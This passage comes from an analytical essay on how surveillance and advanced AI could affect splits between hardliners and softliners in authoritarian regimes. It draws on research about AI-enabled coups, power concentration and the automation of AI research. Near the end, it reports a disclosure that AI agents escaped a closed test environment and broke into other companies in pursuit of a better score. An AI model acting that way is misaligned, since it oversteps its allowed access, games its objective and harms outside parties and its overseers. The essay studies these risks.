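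These students may have concluded that the march didn't need them. It was an annual and fairly safe event, so few of them needed a crowd for protection. An insider who joins a plot that too few others join may lose everything, as in the threshold model, so we can't infer much about plots from the Hong Kong result. But it suggests that when the danger is low, expecting others to join can make a person either more or less likely to join.

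Neither experiment divides the ruling side, and nobody appears to have tested a split between hardliners and softliners in a laboratory. In a simple experiment, two players could share control of a prize and disagree about admitting a third, and the experimenter could vary whether the one who favoured admission was strong enough to win alone. Students playing for a few dollars could show whether people follow the logic of the models and whether changing the rules changes their choices, but not how a general behaves when a wrong guess means prison, or how much twenty years of friendship with the other generals would matter.

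### Surveillance of the public

*Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay) uses data on 389 campaigns between 1945 and 2013 and reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since 2001. Better surveillance could be one reason, but the trend alone can't establish that. Incidental violence by protesters has also become more common in the same data, and rulers may have learned from their predecessors' mistakes.

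The most careful evidence on surveillance comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area.

It is difficult to measure whether the technology then reduces protest, because officials buy it where they expect trouble, and a city with many cameras might have frequent protests for that reason alone. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how many people are willing to demonstrate but does not depend on local politics. They found that favourable weather increased unrest less in places where the police had already bought more of the technology.

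Suppose good weather raises the number of protests from 10 to 14 in one city and from 10 to 12 in a city with more facial recognition. The estimated effect of the extra facial recognition is the difference between the two increases, which is two fewer protests. The weather is effectively random, but purchases of the technology are not, so cities that bought it might also have improved their policing in other ways. The study also measured only protests that happened, and people who stay at home because of cameras may be as dissatisfied as before.

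Surveillance may also change what people get from the government. Xu Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), compared Chinese counties before and after they adopted digital surveillance systems. Adoption led to more spending on public security, more arrests of political activists, and fewer public goods. Xu argues that rulers have to keep everyone reasonably content when they can't identify their opponents. Once they can, they may arrest the most dangerous ones and spend less on everyone else.

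Accurate information should also make rulers less prone to the misjudgment in Przeworski's liberalization game, and it would weaken the softliners' argument that the regime needs a freer society to stay informed.

But surveillance may not work as well as its buyers hope. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* that preference falsification also distorts what AI systems learn, because they learn from what people do and write. He studied automated censorship of Chinese social media and found that more repression made the systems less accurate. Simply collecting more data did not easily fix this, though data from freer societies helped. The problem may be smaller when a ruler only wants to know who attended a march.

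### Surveillance of insiders

None of this research measures whether digital monitoring keeps ministers, generals or party officials loyal. Those who monitor insiders have little reason to publish the results, and plots that fail because their members are too afraid to talk to each other leave no record. Data on security forces are not much help yet either. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new dataset for studying defection, but it ends just as the Chinese purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied were beginning.

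There are still good reasons to expect digital surveillance to affect defection. Insiders planning to move against a ruler have to sound one another out, and monitoring makes that more dangerous. In 1977 Geisel had to keep Brazil's generals from attending a single meeting, but a ruler who could monitor everyone's phones and movements could discourage such meetings all the time. Monitoring could also expose shirking, which depends on commanders not knowing whether a patrol failed to find protesters or didn't look. Location data and body cameras could show them which it was.

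In 2019 Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* on Zero Trust, a Chinese AI system that cross-checked government databases for signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers. It had helped to catch 8,721 officials since 2012, in trials covering 30 counties and cities. But several local governments had stopped using it, and researchers on the project described resistance from officials. This is a news report about corruption, so it can't show how monitoring affects political loyalty, but it suggests that insiders can sometimes block a system aimed at them, at least when they control the databases it needs.

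Monitoring insiders has another drawback for a ruler, because whoever operates the system gains power over everyone it covers. Jonathan Ansfield and Ian Johnson reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that officials in Chongqing, a city run by the party leader Bo Xilai, had tapped a phone call to President Hu Jintao. According to their sources, Bo's police chief, Wang Lijun, managed the city's wiretapping. After the two men fell out, Wang fled to an American consulate in February 2012 with evidence linking Bo's wife to the murder of a British businessman. Bo lost his posts and later received a life sentence. The party settled a dangerous quarrel among its leaders without giving outsiders any share in decisions.

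In Peru, outsiders did gain from a similar weakness. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, secretly filmed himself bribing politicians, judges and media owners. The tapes gave him a hold over them, but they were also evidence against him. In September 2000 a small cable channel that he had not bribed broadcast a tape of him paying an opposition congressman to change sides. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), show that Montesinos had paid television owners far more than judges or politicians, presumably because he feared publicity most.

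The two cases differ in who could use the secret once it was revealed. Peru still had an independent television channel, an organized opposition and elections, however unfair, while in China the evidence about Bo mainly helped his rivals in the party.

A ruler might try to prevent such leaks by having several operators watch one another, much as some rulers set up rival armed units. Rival units are associated with more defection among soldiers during uprisings, but nobody has measured whether the same is true of people who run surveillance systems. Insiders could also want monitoring for their own protection. A record that all of them could read might restrain the ruler, as the council does in Myerson's model. If only the ruler could read it, he could learn of their complaints before they learned of each other's.

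## Whether advanced AI removes the softliners' leverage

Monitoring makes it dangerous for softliners to look for allies. Advanced AI could also make allies outside the ruling group useless if they no longer had anything that rulers needed.

### The replacement argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the Oxford research organization Forethought, gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts from Svolik's observation that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers, civil servants and workers can refuse to cooperate, which keeps power somewhat spread out. AI systems that outperformed the best human experts and could control robots might do all of these people's work for one person or a small group.

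Davidson and colleagues also estimate how many AI workers there could be. By 2030, the largest AI company may have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations a second, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Amazon takes about 1.5 million people to run, according to Rose Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration*, so the low figure is somewhat smaller than Amazon's workforce. But AI workers running around the clock would each work nearly five times as many hours as a person.

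If this argument is right, insiders are replaceable too. A leader who came to power with human help could later use AI to replace even his closest allies. Softliners' objections would then no longer matter, and outsiders would no longer be worth recruiting.

Davidson and colleagues say this would require systems far more capable than those of 2025, and governments and armed forces would have to adopt them. They don't expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because many people will press for systems that follow the law. But they worry that leaders will push for personal loyalty anyway, and that it will be hard to specify what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what the law is.

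Other writers have extended the argument from a dictator's coalition to the whole population. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a post on an OpenAI blog that gives only Ball's own view, describes the modern state as a long bargain with the people who fight for it, staff it and pay its taxes. It quotes David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. In the essay Ball quotes, Hume allowed that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but thought he still had to lead his guards by their opinions. If machines replaced the guards, the sultan might not have to rely on opinion at all.

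Hadshar has since put more weight on slow economic change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she described labour as valuable property that nobody can seize, because a government can lock a worker up but can't take the work. She said that she and Davidson disagree about how central deliberate power grabs are, and that she considers economic forces and people's ability to understand events more important than he does.

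*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. A split in the ruling group is one of those means, and it could fail for different reasons depending on what softliners relied on for leverage.

### What rulers need from other people

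| Source of leverage | What it gave softliners | What AI would have to do | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and taxes | Partners who could stop production | Most paid work, including physical work | Jobs that machines do badly |
| Enforcers | Troops who might hesitate or change sides | Police and fight, reliably | People who maintain and direct the machines |
| Legitimacy | A reason to offer elections | Win consent cheaply, or make it unnecessary | The insiders' own beliefs |
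| Foreign backing | Money, recognition and refuge | Make the country self-sufficient | Chip suppliers and rival powers |
| Expertise | A threat to resign | Research, and checks on other AI systems | A few reviewers and engineers |
| Access to the systems | A means of defending an opening | Let one person run everything | Controls that no one person can change |

Poland's strikes in 1988 gave its softliners a reason to negotiate, because the government needed the strikers to go back to work. Suppose a government collects 100 a year in revenue, 80 of it from people's work. A strike by half the workforce costs it revenue at a rate of 40 a year. If AI companies later supply 90 and the workforce 10, the same strike costs it only 5 a year. Softliners could then no longer argue to their colleagues that the country would go bankrupt without a deal.

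*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares this future to rentier states, which are funded by oil or other resources instead of their citizens' work. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of such states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies have given their citizens a good deal of money but very little political power. Hadshar makes the same distinction when she argues that people who live on handouts, even generous ones, are less secure than people who can strike.

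Norway is the usual counterexample, since it has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy. Hadshar says this may be because Norway had strong institutions before the oil arrived, or because oil makes up too little of its revenue to do harm. She puts the share at roughly 30 percent in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. A handful of countries are too few to show which explanation is right. Today's democracies could survive automation if strong institutions are enough, but they may not if the share of revenue is what counts, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

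Physical work may be the last to be automated. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that a Google robotics model had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. A factory can tolerate a 4 percent failure rate in sorting parts, but an electricity grid can't tolerate that rate in its operations. For some years, a few thousand grid engineers might therefore have more leverage than several million office workers, and softliners would do well to consider this when looking for partners.

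*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) points out that enforcers can be disloyal in two ways. They can stage a coup, or they can fail to defend the ruler against an uprising. Machines that reliably obeyed the ruler would do neither. The ruler could benefit without replacing every soldier. Many soldiers in a divided army wait to see who is winning, so even a small force of these machines could help persuade them to side with the ruler.

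People also learn that something is wrong when officials refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the American attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals caused a public outcry that badly damaged Nixon. An AI system that carried out such an order would give the public no resignation to react to. If it refused, the only trace might be an entry in a log that the ruler controlled.

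Armies tend to adopt new technology slowly, which should give human soldiers some time. Hadshar accepts this but isn't reassured, because an army with little practice in vetting AI might delay adopting it for years and then deploy it in a hurry when threatened by a rival.

Legitimacy is harder to assess because AI might leave the institutions in place. O'Donnell and Schmitter's softliners wanted elections because their regime needed some form of consent. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), protests and public consultations may become less effective as a state depends less on human cooperation and gets better at predicting resistance. People might still vote while the important decisions were made elsewhere. In Hadshar's version, candidates compete to offer the largest handouts, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

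If this is right, softliners could win the argument for opening the regime and still change very little. Hardliners resist elections because they might be removed, so they would have no reason to resist an election that couldn't remove them, and they might even welcome it. The regime would have opened without giving outsiders any protected share in decisions.

Foreign backing is the source of leverage that AI seems least likely to remove soon. A country with the best AI might need fewer loans and less trade, but no country currently makes the most advanced chips alone. The factories are mostly in Taiwan, and they depend on machines from the Netherlands. A foreign supplier's threat to cut off sales works slowly, since chips already installed keep running for years. The supplier also controls this leverage, and might prefer to use it to get a security guarantee rather than rights for another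 country's citizens.

Foreign pressure can also make rulers more stubborn. Kaire argues that leaders who liberalize their economies under outside pressure become especially repressive if they also fear international prosecution, because they could be put on trial if they lost office.

Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that rival powers helped end both Nazi Germany, by conquering it, and the Soviet Union, largely by outperforming it. A single AI power that dominated the world would have no such rivals. If a group controlled only one country among several, it would still have rivals, and its softliners would have somewhere to flee.

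### Expertise and the evidence from 2026

Expertise matters more to a group that controls advanced AI than it did to most juntas. If only one insider understands a vital system, the leader has to take that person's threat to leave seriously, unless AI can do the job. The best available evidence on whether it can comes from AI companies, where staff have been handing over their own work to AI.

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported one such measurement in September. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of it that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

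People who still do a quarter of the work may have more than a quarter of the leverage, because all the other work may have to wait for theirs. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. This is an instance of Amdahl's law. If AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous, the last tenth takes as long as before, so the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, and the people who do the last tenth can stop it.

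The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a scenario from the same Anthropic report in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Ten resignations would remove a tenth of that company's staff, and possibly everyone who understood some part of the system, compared with a thousandth of the staff at a company of 10,000. Partial automation could increase the leverage of the people who stay while removing everyone else's. Whether this helps outsiders depends on who those 100 people are. A leader can choose 100 people for loyalty, and pay them extremely well, much more easily than 10,000.

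Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how far they have automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that the evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and thought the report's survey of model use offered little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. METR also criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

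Staff could therefore lose much of their leverage while humans were still formally in charge, and outsiders might not find out until later. Outsiders and softliners do best by bargaining while rulers still need people, but the companies are currently better placed than anyone else to know how long rulers will need them.

### Leverage and vetoes

Access to the AI systems could give softliners a way to stop a crackdown, which Zhao Ziyang lacked in 1989. But outsiders would lose the protection of this veto if the softliner who held it died, lost their post or changed their mind. Leverage that outsiders hold themselves, such as railway workers' ability to strike, doesn't depend on who is in the ruling group.

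A veto lets softliners block actions but not push them through. Suppose five people control the systems and any major action needs the agreement of four. Two softliners can prevent a crackdown, but the three hardliners can also prevent an opening. Outsiders would still be excluded, but they would be safer than before and might be able to use that safety to organize. Under simple majority rule, the two softliners could not block anything.

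Softliners with enough access to the AI may not need outsiders. In a group of three where any two can overrule the third, a softliner needs the support of only one colleague. If each colleague is independently 50 percent likely to agree, the chance that at least one does is 75 percent. Outsiders contribute nothing to that victory and can expect only what the winners choose to give them. In Brazil, the opposition's strength in elections pushed Geisel's political opening further than he had planned. If elections no longer gave outsiders that strength, a similar opening might stop wherever the softliners wanted.

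A recent dispute in the United States shows how much a veto depends on whether somebody else will do the job. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms it had rejected. Nearly a thousand employees of those two companies signed a letter urging their employers to refuse too. A joint refusal would have been much harder for the Pentagon to work around than Anthropic's alone.

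The government can also block the developers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. As long as governments and companies can each stop the other, neither fully controls the technology. Hadshar points out that this makes safeguards awkward to design. Auditing AI for secret loyalties makes it harder for a company's leaders to seize power, but it also removes a hidden tool that a well-intentioned company might have used to stop an abusive government.

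Softliners could use a veto, while they still had one, to secure one for outsiders. They might insist, for instance, that the AI systems also require an elected legislature's approval. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that democratic governments buy military AI from several independent providers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

The softliners might still take the legislature's approval away once the hardliners had gone. Hadshar raises the possibility that AI systems could enforce agreements indefinitely, though she is unsure that this is technically feasible and worries that rulers would use it to divide the world among themselves. If it worked, softliners could also use it to make a binding promise to outsiders, which earlier softliners could not do. Outsiders would need to be able to check that the system did what the insiders claimed,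 and they would need enough leverage to get it installed.

### The threshold example with advanced AI

In the earlier threshold example, an insider who stood to gain 6 or lose 10 joined a move only if its chance of success was above 0.70. Advanced AI could make failure worse for him. In an ordinary regime, a failed plotter may hide, or survive because colleagues need his skills or fear his supporters. AI might find him, do his job and keep his supporters off the streets. Suppose he now loses 30 if the move fails. Joining is worth 6p − 30(1 − p) and staying is still worth 4(1 − p), so joining is better when 40p > 34, that is, when p is above 0.85.

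The loss of useful allies lowers the actual chance. With a rail strike standing in for one of the five insiders it needed out of ten, the move had a 0.83 chance of success instead of 0.62. If AI can run the railways, the strike contributes nothing. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

| Situation | Chance required | Actual chance | Does the insider join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regime, with a rail strike | 0.70 | 0.83 | Yes |
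| Ordinary regime, without a strike | 0.70 | 0.62 | No |
| Failure costs 30, strike still works | 0.85 | 0.83 | No |
| Failure costs 30, strike has no effect | 0.85 | 0.62 | No |
| The same, with each of the ten only 40 percent likely to join | 0.85 | 0.37 | No |

The harsher penalty alone is enough to stop this insider, even if the strike still works. The last row is probably closest to what would happen, because the other ten face the same penalty and would also become more cautious. Encouraging news helps less than in the ordinary regime. If each of the ten were 60 percent likely to join, the chance of success without a strike would be about 0.83, which was high enough there but is slightly too low here.

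In this calculation, outside help could restore the softliners' chances. If a foreign country could shelter those who failed, the loss from failure would return to 10 and the required chance of success to 0.70. A foreign government or a rival AI developer might also replace the railway workers as the outside ally, bringing the actual chance back to 0.83. The insider would then join, but the softliners would owe their success to another government or company, and ordinary citizens would have no more leverage than before.

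### Reasons to doubt the argument

The replacement argument is strongest if a single group has much better AI than anyone else, and so far nobody has kept a lead for long. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that an Anthropic model had overtaken one from Google on a widely used index of AI performance. As long as several developers have AI of similar quality, a disaffected insider can go to another employer, and other groups can build systems the ruler doesn't control. Hadshar concedes that power might remain spread out by default, since automated research may not give any company a runaway lead and most people who are powerful today would lose from extreme concentration. But a government could remove some of this protection by merging or closing the rival companies in its territory.

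AI systems might also refuse orders if developers trained them to reject unlawful ones. Each copy could then act like a conscientious soldier, and none would give in because others had. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* doubts that any army would buy such a weapon, because armies want machines that carry out their will. This seems right about hardliners, but softliners and legislatures might want these machines because they wouldn't obey hardliners unconditionally. Disagreement over whether to install the restriction could itself split hardliners from softliners. Whoever could retrain the systems afterwards would decide whether the restriction lasted.

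AI might also disobey a ruler without anyone intending it to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies in pursuit of a better score. Such incidents might make a ruler hesitate to replace his human guards with AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they can't threaten a machine into obedience and will have growing numbers of redundant, unhappy citizens.

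The point about threats is sound, and unreliable AI probably would prolong rulers' dependence on people. The appeal to unhappy citizens is weaker. Discontent has usually been common under dictatorships, and the replacement argument is that people will have nothing to withhold, however unhappy they are. A ruler might also trust the systems too early and lose control of them, which would leave no ruling group for outsiders to bargain with.

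Softliners who act from conviction could reach a different decision. Suppose one of them values an open society so highly that success is worth 30 instead of 6, while failure is still worth −30. Joining is then better once the chance of success exceeds 0.53, so this insider would join even without outside help, when the chance is 0.62. Zhao took such a risk when he refused to carry out martial law, but he lost, and Mainwaring found few true democrats among those who began the earlier openings. Conviction would matter more under advanced AI because the self-interested reasons for an opening would be weaker. Outsiders would then depend heavily on the character of a few people they had no part in choosing.

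Some observers might look for such people among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 employees of leading AI companies at its launch. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research, but did not ask their employers to slow down immediately.

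This is weak evidence of a split. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. According to Axios, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development. Employees and bosses who want the same thing aren't dividing into factions. They describe competition as the obstacle, since each company fears that others will overtake it if it slows down alone. People can also want to develop AI more slowly without wanting to share decisions about it with outsiders.

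The earlier letter about military uses is a somewhat better candidate, because the staff were urging their employers to refuse terms those employers were reportedly negotiating. But most of the signatories were employees outside any ruling group. Their leverage comes from their expertise and lasts only while their companies can't do without them.

### A junta, a party or a clique

Geddes found that a quarrel has different effects in a junta, a ruling party and a personal ruler's clique, so it matters which of these a group controlling advanced AI would resemble. It might at first resemble a junta, with several people of similar standing who each control something the others need. Company executives might also have comfortable careers to return to, as officers do.

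Officers who hand over the government keep their army, which helps protect them afterwards. Members of a controlling group who handed over the AI systems would keep no comparable protection, and if they kept the systems, they would not really have given up power. They might also worry less than officers do about a split turning violent. Soldiers dread fighting their own comrades, but two factions that fought through machines might risk few of their own people. For both reasons, the group would be less likely than a junta to leave power just to preserve its unity.

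A ruling party shares office with critics partly because it needs many people to run the country and win its elections. AI could do much of their work, so the party would have less reason to keep them happy. A small group that controls AI would be more like a ruling party if hundreds of officials had access to the systems under rules that no leader could easily change. China's ruling party is large enough for this, but Kaire notes that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology, which places control of AI near Xi's inner circle.

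If one person could cut off everyone else's access to the AI systems, the group would be a clique. Its members would depend on the leader for everything, and AI might make them very easy to replace. Like the moderates in Geddes's personalist regimes, an insider who joined the opposition only after the leader had pushed him out would already have lost what made him most useful, which here is his access. He could still tell outsiders how the systems worked and what the group had done with them, which might be valuable if an independent press, a court or a rival government could use the information.

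A group of equals could also turn into a clique without any open quarrel. A leader who took over administering the shared AI systems might come to dominate his colleagues faster than Pinochet did, by changing permissions in ways they didn't notice or understand. Matthei could still defy Pinochet in 1988 because he commanded the air force. A member of a controlling group would need something comparable, such as a share of the AI systems that the leader couldn't switch off.
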